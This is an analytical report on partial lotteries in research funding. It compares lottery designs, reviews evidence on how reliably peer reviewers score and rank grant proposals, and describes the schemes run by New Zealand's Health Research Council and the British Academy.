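# Partial lotteries in grantmaking as a check on individual judgement

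## What a partial lottery is and which decisions it replaces

Suppose a research funder's panel reads 100 proposals and judges 40 good enough to fund, but the funder has money for only 20. Ordinarily the panel would rank the 40 and the funder would pay for the top 20. Under a partial lottery, the panel does not rank the 40, and the funder draws 20 of them at random, so each has a 50% chance.

In a partial lottery, experts first judge the proposals, and the funder then draws some or all of the winners at random from those that qualify. Funders also call this partial randomisation or a modified lottery. In a full lottery, every eligible applicant enters and nobody reviews the proposals. In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) wrote that they knew of no funder that had ever run one. In this report, the quality bar is the minimum judgement a proposal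 must receive to enter the draw. The pool is the set of proposals in the draw, and the funding line is the point in a ranking at which the budget runs out.

### Where each form puts the draw

In a threshold lottery, every proposal that clears the quality bar has the same chance of funding, as with the 40 above. The panel decides only whether each proposal clears the bar, and the draw determines which of those are funded. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the most common design and lists the Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy among its users.

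A funding-line lottery keeps the panel's ranking and uses chance only for proposals near the funding line. With the same 100 proposals, the panel might fund its top 15 outright and draw lots for the last five awards among those it ranked 16th to 25th. The proposals ranked 26th to 40th get nothing, although the panel thought them worth funding. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a version of this lottery, as does Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC). According to NERC (2025), a scheme it opened in 2023 allows it to draw lots among proposals that are highly competitive but below the very highest tier.

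The share of awards left to chance varies widely within this form. Some funders draw only to break a tie at the funding line, and if there is no tie there is no draw. Others reserve a fixed share of the awards for chance. At the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, a panel chose the strongest proposals for half of the money and the foundation drew the other winners from what remained, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. (*A Principled Approach* counts the foundation among the threshold lotteries, which does not fit that account.)

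The share of awards decided by lot matters more than what a scheme is called. Feliciani and colleagues simulated calls with 100 proposals, five reviewers and enough money to fund half of the applicants. When lots decided a tenth of the awards, the results barely differed from ordinary peer review in how well they matched the panel's own considered judgement or how much they reflected its bias. The results were close to those of a threshold lottery when the share rose to nine tenths. The researchers found no literature explaining or evaluating any funder's choice of share.

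The third form, the lottery-first scheme, stretches the definition because the draw comes before the expert judging. For example, 100 researchers might each send in a paragraph. The funder draws 50 of them at random, those 50 write full proposals, and a panel ranks the proposals and funds the best 20. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German foundation that draws from expressions of interest of at most 1,500 characters.

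### Where a person's preferences enter

UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), which the main British public research funder commissioned, sets out how a grant decision usually runs. An applicant submits, staff check eligibility, two or three outside experts review, a panel ranks, and the funder's leadership signs off. Choices that come before the application, and bargaining over its content, belong on the list too. That gives seven points at which somebody's preferences can shape what gets funded:

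1. choosing the subject of the call, which settles who has anything to apply for;
2. inviting applicants, whether by open advertisement, by writing to people one already rates, or by holding an event at which researchers form teams;
3. screening, when staff or a board drop applications before any full review;
4. scoring each proposal that survives;
5. ranking the proposals against one another;
6. reshaping the project, for instance by asking for a smaller budget, another method or an extra collaborator;
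7. final approval.

Different people hold these powers in a large agency, but in a small one a single grantmaker (someone a funder employs or appoints to find, judge and recommend grants) may hold most of them. UKRI calls the extreme case "programme manager's discretion". Applications go straight to the manager, who can recommend funding or even decide alone, usually without peer or panel review.

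| Point | Threshold lottery | Funding-line lottery | Lottery-first scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the call | No change | No change | No change |
| Inviting applicants | No change | No change | No change |
| Screening | No change | No change | Draw replaces it, apart from eligibility checks |
| Scoring | Shrinks to pass or fail | No change | No change for the proposals drawn |
| Ranking | Draw replaces it above the bar | Draw replaces it near the funding line | No change for the proposals drawn |
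| Reshaping the project | No change | No change | No change |
| Final approval | Draw picks the winners; leadership signs off | Same, for the drawn awards only | No change |

Most of the cells read "no change". A lottery takes over one decision, or part of one, and whoever holds the others keeps them.

The fewer proposals the panel passes, the less the draw decides. If the funder can pay for 20 proposals and the panel passes 40, the draw eliminates half of them, but if the panel passes 22, the draw eliminates only two and the panel has very nearly picked the winners itself. Golberg, in *Arma 2022*, points out that the higher a funder sets the threshold, the greater the risk that biases simply move into the filtering.

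Screening deserves particular suspicion because it is the least visible step. The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! scheme, which funded speculative ideas in the sciences and engineering, received between 425 and 824 applications a call and made between 13 and 37 grants. According to *Research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, 2022), the foundation's own staff, who held doctorates in the relevant or neighbouring disciplines, drew up the shortlist for the jury. A draw at the end cannot bring back an application that a staff member dropped at the start. Luebber and colleagues point out that it also cannot help people who never applied because they lacked the time, support or confidence.

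The last two rows of the table are less secure than they look. A grantmaker who cannot promise an award has less to bargain with, but can still demand changes as a condition of entering the pool, or renegotiate with the winners afterwards. A funder can also let staff make some awards outside the draw. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose a threshold lottery for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that would let the agency's program officers separately fund applicants who repeatedly qualified but lost, or important fields that bad luck had left short of money. This provision is humane, but it returns some discretion to individuals.

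### Taste, and why a funder might want a check on it

It matters who judges a proposal only when competent judges would disagree about it. "Taste" here means the part of a grantmaker's judgement that other competent judges, shown the same proposal, would not share. The term is not a criticism, because a grantmaker who backs an applicant whom three colleagues would turn down may have seen something they missed, or may just have a weakness for that style of work.

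The model behind the simulation by Feliciani and colleagues helps to separate the ingredients. It treats the evaluation of a proposal as a sum:

evaluation = r + e + λb

Here r is the evaluation the panel would give with unlimited time and knowledge, e is random error, b is some attribute of the proposal that ought not to count (the applicant's gender, say), and λ is the weight the panel gives that attribute anyway. In the model, r can differ between panels because the model's designers doubt that anyone can assess research quality objectively. Two judges can disagree because they hold different considered standards, because one made an error, or because one leans towards a certain kind of applicant. Taste can include all of these, but not a leaning that every judge shares. If every judge favours famous universities, comparing their scores will not reveal that bias. Within the pool, a draw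 reduces the effect of both individual and shared leanings.

A partial lottery dilutes a grantmaker's insight as well as their errors, which is the main objection to using one. The case for a check needs reasons that don't depend on a low opinion of grantmakers, and there are two decent ones. First, insight and error look alike on the day of the decision, and research can take years to show which it was. Second, a grantmaker who decides fifty grants applies the same leanings fifty times, so the leanings add up across the portfolio, while random slips would tend to cancel out.

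Scarce funding makes this worse. Fang and Casadevall argue that an applicant can survive a hostile reviewer when money is plentiful, but when only a few proposals succeed, one negative assessment is often enough to get a proposal rejected. NIH reviewers typically serve four-year terms, so a handful of people can steer a field for some time. Panels reduce the influence of individual taste but don't remove it. According to an article on the LSE Impact Blog (2019), changing a panel's members can change its decisions dramatically, because differences in expertise and "subjective taste" affect how the group reaches consensus.

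### Where the idea came from

The modern debate began in 1998, when the journalist Daniel Greenberg proposed in *The Lancet* that funders drop their expensive panels and distribute money at random among qualified applicants. He observed that reviewers rate most applicants as worthy and can hardly tell those just above the funding line from those just below it. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, quotes him as wanting the system to "sanctify chance as the determining factor". In 2007 the economist Elise Brezis described the milder version, in which a panel sorts proposals into three piles and holds a lottery only for the middle one.

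In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first public agency to use a partial lottery, for its Explorer Grants. The best-known argument for partial lotteries came later, from two American microbiologists, Fang and Casadevall. They proposed their plan in a newspaper article in 2014 and set it out fully in 2016, by which time they could cite New Zealand as a precedent.

They noted that some NIH institutes were funding only about a tenth of applications. They argued that reviewers can recognise an infeasible or badly conceived proposal but cannot reliably rank the good ones, and they called the existing system "already in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They proposed that reviewers only screen out the weak applications, with a lottery choosing among the rest. If there was money for 10% of applications, the pool might hold the best 20 to 30%, giving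 each entrant a chance of between a third and a half. Losers could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting their applications, and nobody could enter more than one application at a time.

The case for a partial lottery depends on reviewers being good at screening out weak proposals but bad at ranking strong ones. The draw discards useful information if reviewers can rank strong proposals, and if they cannot screen, the pool is as arbitrary as the ranking the lottery replaces.

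Funders were slow to adopt lotteries. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, described New Zealand's council as the only funding agency bold enough to try one and thought agency staff and politicians elsewhere would find the idea unpalatable. Egger, writing in *Random selection for science funding* as president of the Swiss National Science Foundation's research council, thought a general lottery would be hard to justify in Switzerland, where success rates were much higher, and suggested drawing lots only among borderline proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation began using lotteries in 2017, the Swiss in 2018 and the Austrian Science Fund in 2019. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, also list the European Research Council and national funders in Ireland and Sweden.

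### What funders say they want from it

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier study of funders' motives, which found that fairness was the strongest. Funders meant several things by fairness: that a draw is blind to an applicant's institution, gender, race and discipline, that it offers a way to decide once peer review has reached its limits, and that the rule is easy to explain to unsuccessful applicants. The summary does not list limiting any one person's influence as a separate motive, although that aim is prominent in Fang and Casadevall's essay.

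Funders also hope to save panel time. Discussion tends to concentrate on proposals near the funding line, where the proposals are most alike and the arguments for and against each no longer persuade panellists. The UK Metascience Unit, in guidance that Goldberg and colleagues quote, expects panellists to spend less time on these proposals because they can "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to chance.

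Some funders want bolder research. Bendiscioli and colleagues explain that when money is short and a panel must reach consensus, reviewers seem to favour projects that are likely to succeed. The Volkswagen Foundation worried about this in a scheme it had designed for risky ideas. The jury of eight to ten people could not cover every subject equally well, and the scheme funded a narrower range of topics than the foundation had expected. The foundation hoped a draw would give neglected subjects and unconventional ideas a better chance.

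The remaining motive is to be open about some of the luck already involved in grant decisions, which depend partly on who sits on the panel and the order in which it considers applications. Funders are wary of such openness. Egger feared that a draw might make his foundation look unwilling or unable to assess applications, and research leaders who had pioneered lotteries told Times Higher Education that the risk to a funder's reputation could be considerable (*Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders*, 2021).

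## How much a decision depends on who reads the proposal

The amount of information a random draw discards depends partly on how much competent reviewers agree. Researchers measure this agreement by having several reviewers score each proposal independently and comparing the scores.

### From one reviewer to nine

Scores vary because proposals differ and because reviewers of the same proposal differ. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the proposals. For a single reviewer, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define it as

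r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between proposals and σ² is the variance among scores given to the same proposal. This ratio is a form of the intraclass correlation, and it equals the correlation between two independent reviewers' scores. At 0, one reviewer's score is no help in guessing another's. At 1, they always agree.

Most funders average several scores. Independent disagreements partly cancel in an average, so with n reviewers σ² shrinks to σ²/n while τ² stays the same. Putting σ²/n into the definition and simplifying gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

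R_n = n·r / (1 + (n−1)·r)

Results from a British trial can be used to check the formula. UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science* describes a scheme in which applicants each reviewed eight to ten of one another's proposals, so every proposal received an unusually large number of scores. *A year in metascience (2025)*, by the UK Metascience Unit, the government team behind the trial, reports a reliability of 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine.

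Running the formula backwards from three reviewers gives the reliability of one:

r = 0.4 / (3 − 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

Running it forwards from there predicts the figure for nine:

R_9 = 9 × 0.182 / (1 + 8 × 0.182) ≈ 0.67

The prediction is close to the observed 0.7.

For a funder relying on one reviewer, 0.18 means that 18% of the variation in scores reflects the proposals and 82% reflects who read them and the reader's mood at the time. The table shows how many winners two separate sets of reviewers would share if such a funder had 100 proposals and 20 awards, and scores followed a bell curve. Two random selections would share four winners on average.

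| Reviewers in each set | Reliability | Winners in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 5 or 6 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 7 or 8 |
| 9 | 0.67 | about 11 |

The first row makes a single reviewer look slightly worse than they are, because it compares them with another reviewer who is just as erratic. One reviewer's score has a correlation of about 0.43 (the square root of 0.18) with the average score of a very large group of similar reviewers, which is a real but weak signal.

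More reviewers would help, but Coe comments in *Metascience comes of age* that finding nine for each proposal is exceptionally hard when funders already struggle to recruit enough.

The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable and their errors as independent, so any bias they all share counts as agreement and raises the figure. A high figure shows that another panel would have chosen much the same proposals, but it does not show that those proposals were the right ones.

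### Estimates from other funders

The British figure for one reviewer is low but not an outlier. Erosheva and colleagues collected earlier estimates and added two of their own, from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises reviews for research programmes. The Norwegian figures come from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026).

| Funder or review body | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of the reviewers used |
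|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |

The Norwegian study is the largest, drawing on 134,991 reviews from 2013 to 2024. Reliability of 0.75 is considered good by a common rule of thumb. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach that level, but they used 3 to 5 on average.

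Before analysing the data, Hesselberg and colleagues registered a prediction that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree more than general panel members. Instead, the experts' scores were about 15% further apart. The researchers suggest that experts notice more points on which informed people differ, or that funders send them the hardest applications. Disagreement was about 6% lower among reviewers with a duty to read in depth.

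In Norway, adjusting scores to account for some reviewers being harsher than others would have cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. The rest came from how individual reviewers scored particular applications. Those differences could reflect taste, but also carelessness or a bad day, and a funder cannot separate these causes using the scores when each reviewer reads each application only once.

Reviewers can also give nearly identical scores and still have low reliability. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability, 0.18. Its applications all received similar marks, so even small gaps were enough to change their ranking. The same caution applies to the most encouraging result in the literature. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among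 the experts, usually three, who assessed each proposal for these European research grants, and suggests that the proposals' generally high quality may be part of the reason. When nearly all proposals score well, reviewers will agree that they are good but may not agree on which is best.

The Marie Curie article cites earlier studies in which panel discussion brought members' scores closer together without making the final score more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that this can happen when members defer to a senior colleague or anchor on the first opinion they hear. The members then agree with one another, but a second panel might have reached a different answer.

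### Deciding the same proposals twice

The most direct test is to have two groups judge the same proposals. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the best-known attempt in 1981, which Harnad (1985) describes in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. The team took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. The team sent each one to about four new reviewers and concluded that the new scores would have reversed a quarter of the NSF's decisions.

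Tossing a coin would have reversed half of the funding decisions. Cole, Cole and Simon therefore estimated that a proposal's fate depended about half on the merits of the proposal and its applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad thought this overdramatic. The team had counted a reversal whenever a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, but the foundation's staff did not decide by rankings alone. They also read the reviewers' comments and, in economics, had a panel's advice. He also pointed out that the count of reversals added nothing to a simpler statistic in the same study, the correlation between the old and new average scores, which was between 0.60 and 0.66.

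His arithmetic was right. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 implies that about 28% of proposals will cross the midpoint, which is close to the quarter observed. It also implies a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer, consistent with the other estimates. So the "half luck" verdict is based on the same data as the correlations Harnad called "perfectly respectable".

A 2024 trial by the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany came closer to real decisions because both groups' choices received money. The foundation ran two procedures on the same 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026, *Applicants as reviewers*). In one, staff eliminated half the proposals, two members of an eight-person panel read each remaining one, and the panel discussed 42 and chose 11. In the other, the 323 applicants and co-applicants reviewed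 one another's proposals, with about ten reviewers for each, and the ten proposals with the highest average scores won.

Only three proposals won under both procedures. Picking at random would have produced about one.

The applicants largely agreed with the staff and the panel until the final selection. The staff's shortlist held half the proposals and included nine of the applicants' ten favourites. The panel discussed 42 proposals, less than a third of the field, and these included eight of the ten. The panel then chose three of those eight, while drawing 11 of the 42 at random would have picked about two. The numbers are small, but they fit the claim behind partial lotteries that reviewers are better at screening proposals than at ranking the good ones.

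Butters and colleagues also tested how much the applicants' choices depended on which reviewers each proposal happened to get. They redrew each proposal's scores at random from the ones it had received, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this 500 times. On average, between five and six of the ten winners remained winners. No proposal won every time, and about a quarter never won.

Reviewers' harshness mattered in this study, unlike in Norway. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20.0% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for only 8.9%. After the researchers removed each proposal's highest and lowest scores, those shares roughly swapped. The contrast with Norway may be because the reviewers were competing with the people they scored and each read only four or five proposals.

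In *Distributed Peer Review*, a personal commentary, study co-author Stafford writes that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. In the paper's simulations, however, stability kept improving slowly as the number of reviews per proposal rose to 20. Stafford suspects that reviewers were applying different standards, some caring most about method and others about possible impact. If so, a large enough group would still settle on an average, but that average would depend on the group's mix of standards, and there is no obvious reason to call one mix correct.

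He mentions Dutch research in which two panels judging the same proposals agreed only a little better than chance, and argues that this is as good a reason to improve reviewing as to replace it with a draw. He also raises the possibility of asking reviewers to identify only the proposals that cannot work, perhaps the bottom tenth.

### Agreement about weak proposals and strong ones

The most quoted evidence against peer review is *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recreated the NIH's review process for 25 applications and found no agreement among the reviewers, with an estimated reliability of 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). They wrote that the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. A 2020 paper co-written by Elise Brezis, the economist who had proposed the three-pile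 lottery, went further and cited the result as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper in reply. The NIH had funded all 25 applications, either at the first attempt or after revision, so the sample held only strong work. Reliability depends on how much the proposals differ in quality as well as on the reviewers. If σ², the variance among reviewers' scores for the same proposal, is 2 and τ², the variance between proposals, is 1, reliability is 0.33. If removing the weaker proposals cuts τ² to 0.2, reliability drops to 0.09, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

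Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality. The reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three, so the scores were not completely arbitrary. But the estimate was exactly zero whenever they kept less than about the top 69% of applications by score.

That collapse should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers selected the top applications using the same scores they then checked for agreement. This selection narrows the differences between applications' average scores but not reviewers' disagreements about each application, which lowers the estimate of agreement even if reviewers can tell good applications from very good ones. The researchers advise against judging peer review by estimates from such restricted samples.

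The experiment by Pier and colleagues does not have this problem, because the NIH's own reviewers had picked the applications and new reviewers scored them. Even the top of its confidence interval, 0.14, is well below the 0.34 for the full range. The reply therefore refutes the claim that peer review is arbitrary throughout, but not the narrower finding, more important for partial lotteries, that among applications good enough to win, reviewers agreed very little about which were better.

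*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Reviewers scored applications from 1 (best) to 5, and the paper treats any score below 2.0 as a vote to fund. The more expert pairs agreed no more often than the less expert ones.

Chance also explains part of that gap. If each reviewer voted to fund a random quarter of applications, two reviewers would still agree to reject more than half of them. The reviewers' scores differed more on the poor applications than on the good ones, but what matters for a quality bar is the funding decision, which depends on whether an application is excellent or merely good, not on whether it is fair or deficient.

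### Whether scores predict results

Predictive validity, the link between reviewers' scores and later results, needs its own evidence because it can't be inferred from how much reviewers agree. They could agree perfectly and all be wrong, or disagree and still be useful if their average score picked out the research that later succeeded.

Li and Agha (2015) published the largest study, covering more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) summarises their finding that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations on average, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Supporters of peer review took this as vindication.

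Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants would have no chance of funding today. Some had scores worse than the 40th percentile (lower is better), and the NIH now seldom funds anything past the 20th. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Fang and Casadevall had already proposed an NIH lottery, so they had a view to defend.

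Within that range, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better did stand out from those with worse scores, but 17% of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero produced no citations.

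Based on these figures, scores predict very little about how any one grant will turn out, but ranking may still be useful to a funder making thousands of grants. In the same reanalysis, each additional percentile point was associated with an average of 9.6 fewer citations. Grants ten points apart therefore differed by about 96 citations on average, which is substantial given that the median grant had about 128. Scores explain little of the variation in citations because citations vary enormously for other reasons.

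Fang and colleagues suggest that some of the difference is spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant that later winners needed better scores, so newer grants would look better on both measures. However, an earlier analysis of the data found that the award year did not affect the relationship. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises the possibility that the top 2% stood out because well-known applicants attract both good scores and citations.

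*Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* (2018), which followed the first 117 research groups to win a Hungarian grant, reports almost no correlation between reviewers' average scores and later publications, with coefficients from −0.12 to 0.09. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* cites several studies that found review scores to be poor predictors.

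The NIH and Hungarian studies followed only the winners. Nobody can observe what the rejected applicants would have done with the money, so this evidence cannot show how well reviewers separate good proposals from bad. Among the winners, reviewers' rankings only weakly predicted later results. In a chapter revised in January 2026, Boudreau surveys randomised experiments inside working peer review systems and describes the causal research on the subject as limited.

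### When one official decides

The reliability figures above describe reviewers, who typically spend little time on each proposal. In the Volkswagen trial, applicants took a median of an hour over each review and panellists about 35 minutes. A grantmaker may spend days on a proposal, phone the applicant and consult specialists, so their reliability might be higher than 0.18. The Norwegian results support this only modestly, since reading in depth reduced disagreement slightly and expertise increased it. None of these studies tested whether two grantmakers with the same time and access would choose the same projects.

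Most of the evidence on officials with discretion is about how they used it. At the NSF in the 1970s, program directors could depart from the reviewers' scores, and they told researchers that they relied heavily on the written comments. Cole and his colleagues doubted this, partly because average scores predicted the decisions well. Harnad reports that the scores accounted for 92% of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics and 70% in solid-state physics. So directors in chemical dynamics mostly followed the scores, while something else, perhaps the comments or the directors' own preferences, had more influence in solid-state physics.

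NIH officials also depart from the order of scores. Fang and colleagues cite a US government audit which found that 13% of the standard research grants awarded in 2003–2007 went to applications with scores worse than the funding line. A simple comparison of how these projects and other grants performed would be unfair, because officials tend to fund such exceptions late in the year and often with reduced budgets.

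UKRI's review of peer review has the fullest account of what happens when an official decides alone. It reports that such discretion has successfully supported exploratory research, which often led to further funding and significant results. The NSF introduced a scheme of this kind, Small Grants for Exploratory Research, in 1990. The review also says that the approach of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has given its name to this way of funding, is "considered highly successful". Discretion is also faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several funders let programme managers decide because projects had to start at once.

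An official can also back a project that a panel would reject. Suppose three reviewers score a proposal 9, 3 and 3 out of 10. Its average of 5 will lose to a proposal that all three scored 6. If the first reviewer has seen something the others missed, averaging loses that insight, but an official who shares the reviewer's view can fund the work. Harnad made this point more broadly when he argued that some disagreement is essential to science. For a funder looking for rare successes, low reliability may be worth accepting.

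That argument holds only if officials are willing to take the risk, and UKRI found signs that many are not. In one case, staff could award up to 5% of the grant budget at their discretion but used much less. Critics also complain that the process is opaque and rests on one person's opinion, and that the DARPA model may be a "winners' game" that favours established, well-connected researchers.

UKRI rates the evidence on discretion at three stars out of four, which means there are several credible sources but not necessarily firm numbers. The successes it lists are projects that officials chose. Without a record of what happened to the projects they rejected, or of what a panel would have funded with the same money, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the officials' judgement and how much from giving promising people money quickly.

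## Drawing among all proposals above a quality bar: New Zealand and the British Academy

If reviewers can spot weak proposals but cannot reliably rank the good ones, a funder could draw at random among all proposals that pass a quality bar. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has run a threshold lottery of this kind in one scheme since 2013. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run one since 2022. New Zealand's panels let far fewer proposals through, so the draw decides much less there.

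### How New Zealand awards its Explorer Grants

Each Explorer Grant pays up to NZ$150,000 over two years for early work on an idea that could overturn current thinking about health. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, put the scheme at 2% of the council's annual spending. The council's other grants require supporting data, which a new idea may not have yet. The council chose a draw for this scheme partly because it thought scoring risky proposals against one another might be difficult or even inappropriate.

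In the years that Liu and colleagues describe, the process had five steps:

1. The applicant wrote six pages, which the assessors read without knowing who had sent them.
2. The council gave the application to one of four panels (two biomedical, one clinical and one for public health), each with three members. New Zealand is a small country, so members who thought they recognised an applicant were asked to step aside.
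3. Each member judged whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether it was viable, then voted yes or no. A transformative idea could change the field radically and was not just the next step in existing work. A viable one had a plausible method, a suitable research environment and a chance of making enough progress within the grant.
4. Two yes votes put the application in the pool.
5. The council listed the pool in Excel, gave each application a random number, and funded them from the smallest number upwards until the budget ran out.

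Applicants then learned that they were "Funded", "Fundable but not funded" or "Declined".

Very few applications passed the panels and then lost the draw. Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications, of which the panels declined 308, the draw eliminated 30, and 56 won grants. The panels made 91% of the rejections. Of the 30 that lost the draw, 14 did so in the first year, when 17 applications competed for three grants. In 2016 and 2018 the budget covered every application in the pool.

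The draw did little to limit the influence of the assessors' taste. Whenever two panel members disagreed about an application, the third decided the outcome, and people can easily disagree about what counts as "transformative". Anonymity probably did more, because assessors can't favour a friend or a famous name if they don't know whose proposal they are reading. But some applicants told the council that so few people in the country worked in their area that assessors could guess who they were.

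### What the applicants thought

The council invited all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019 to complete an anonymous survey, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% found the draw an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants, 25% did not and the rest were unsure. Support fell to 40% for other types of grant, with 37% against. In an earlier Australian survey, a similar share of researchers (43%) said they would accept a draw if a panel had marked their proposal "Possibly Fund".

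Several supporters added the condition that the proposals in the draw should be equally good. Ten respondents suggested funding the outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the others. That would be closer to a funding-line lottery than to the scheme they had applied to.

The headline approval figure is probably too high, because winners were more likely both to reply and to approve. Among the 2013–2018 applicants, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of those the panels had declined. Of those who replied, 78% of winners and 44% of declined applicants found the draw acceptable.

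The published numbers allow a rough correction. Among the 76 people who replied from the 2013–2018 rounds, 55% found the draw acceptable. Weighting winners, draw losers and declined applicants by their true numbers lowers this to 50%. The council surveyed the 2019 applicants before they knew their results. Of these, 68% replied, and they were more favourable, with 74% finding the draw acceptable. Across both groups, the correction lowers support for the draw from 63% to about 55% for Explorer Grants, and from 40% to about 33% for other grants.

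This correction assumes that applicants who didn't reply felt the same as those with the same result who did. Other biases remain, because the council ran the survey itself and the 2019 applicants were still hoping for its money. The survey also missed any researchers who never applied because they object to lotteries.

The survey also provides almost no evidence of how people feel when they lose by chance, because only five respondents had lost a draw. Three of the five still found a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, and none wanted one for other grants. A panel had rejected the less enthusiastic applicants, so their answers may reflect disappointment with the scheme more than any view of lotteries.

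A quarter of respondents said that the draw changed how they approached or wrote their application. One concentrated on showing that the project met the criteria, knowing that nobody would rank it. Economic models of grant competitions predict that a lottery reduces effort, but 75% of respondents reported spending as much time as they otherwise would have, and only 16% reported spending less. The median application took ten days. Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants kept working hard because they still had to convince the panel. This was sensible, since the panels passed few applications.

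### The Explorer Grants in 2026

The scheme is still running and has made its 2026 awards. According to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026), that university alone won seven grants worth just over NZ$1 million in total. The projects include a test of whether immune cells drive endometriosis and a plan for pharmacists to prescribe HIV prevention drugs.

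The terms have changed since the survey. Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), an application must meet a third criterion: it must be likely to advance Māori health. Two of the three assessors must agree that it meets all three criteria. Grants can now pay for researchers' salaries, and nobody may lead more than one application.

The council has also dropped the committee meeting. In previous years, an application entered the pool automatically if the assessors' online votes were unanimous, and a committee could discuss some of the others. In 2026 the assessors decided which applications entered the pool by online vote alone, and applicants received no feedback from the committee. Without a meeting, a junior assessor cannot defer to a senior one, but each vote matters more because nobody can correct an assessor's misreading.

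The government's preferences also count for more. The council withdraws applications that fall outside the round's scope, such as basic research on biological mechanisms with no demonstrated route to better health. It gives priority to research that could be commercialised, would improve healthcare delivery or would help to meet national health targets. The council's governing body approves the final awards, taking account of government priorities and the balance of its investments. It probably could not do much of that after the draw without departing from the random order.

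The government is abolishing the council. *Research Funding New Zealand*, from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), sets out a plan to divide the council's functions between a new funding body and two ministries. eHealthNews.nz reports that the transition should finish by 2028 if parliament changes the law. In *A new funding strategy for the science system*, MBIE promises that existing contracts will continue and says it has no plans to suspend funding rounds. It is unclear whether the new body will keep the draw.

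### How the British Academy sets its bar

The British Academy's Small Research Grants provide up to £10,000 for research costs over at most two years. Swain (2022), then a vice-president of the Academy, gave its reasons for the draw in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method*. He expected it to be simple and transparent, to save time for assessors and applicants, and to leave less room for unconscious bias. It would also let the Academy give unsuccessful applicants feedback for the first time.

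Ken Emond, the Academy's head of research awards, said in a talk that assessors under the old procedure had spent significant time on "very fine distinctions" at the final stage (Schulz, 2024, *Grants go random to beat bias*). A working group on equality, diversity and inclusion proposed the draw.

The assessors are Fellows of the Academy, scholars whom its existing members have elected. According to the British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, they consider five things:

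- the quality and interest of the proposal
- the applicant's ability to carry it out, judged by their track record
- whether the method is feasible
- whether the timescale is feasible
- whether the costs are appropriate

A proposal that falls short on any of these does not enter the draw. Unlike in New Zealand, the assessors know who the applicant is. They also read a statement from a referee the applicant nominates. An applicant's reputation can therefore help a proposal get into the draw, but it does not affect the proposal's chances once there. Emond said the Academy does not pick favourites to fund before the draw.

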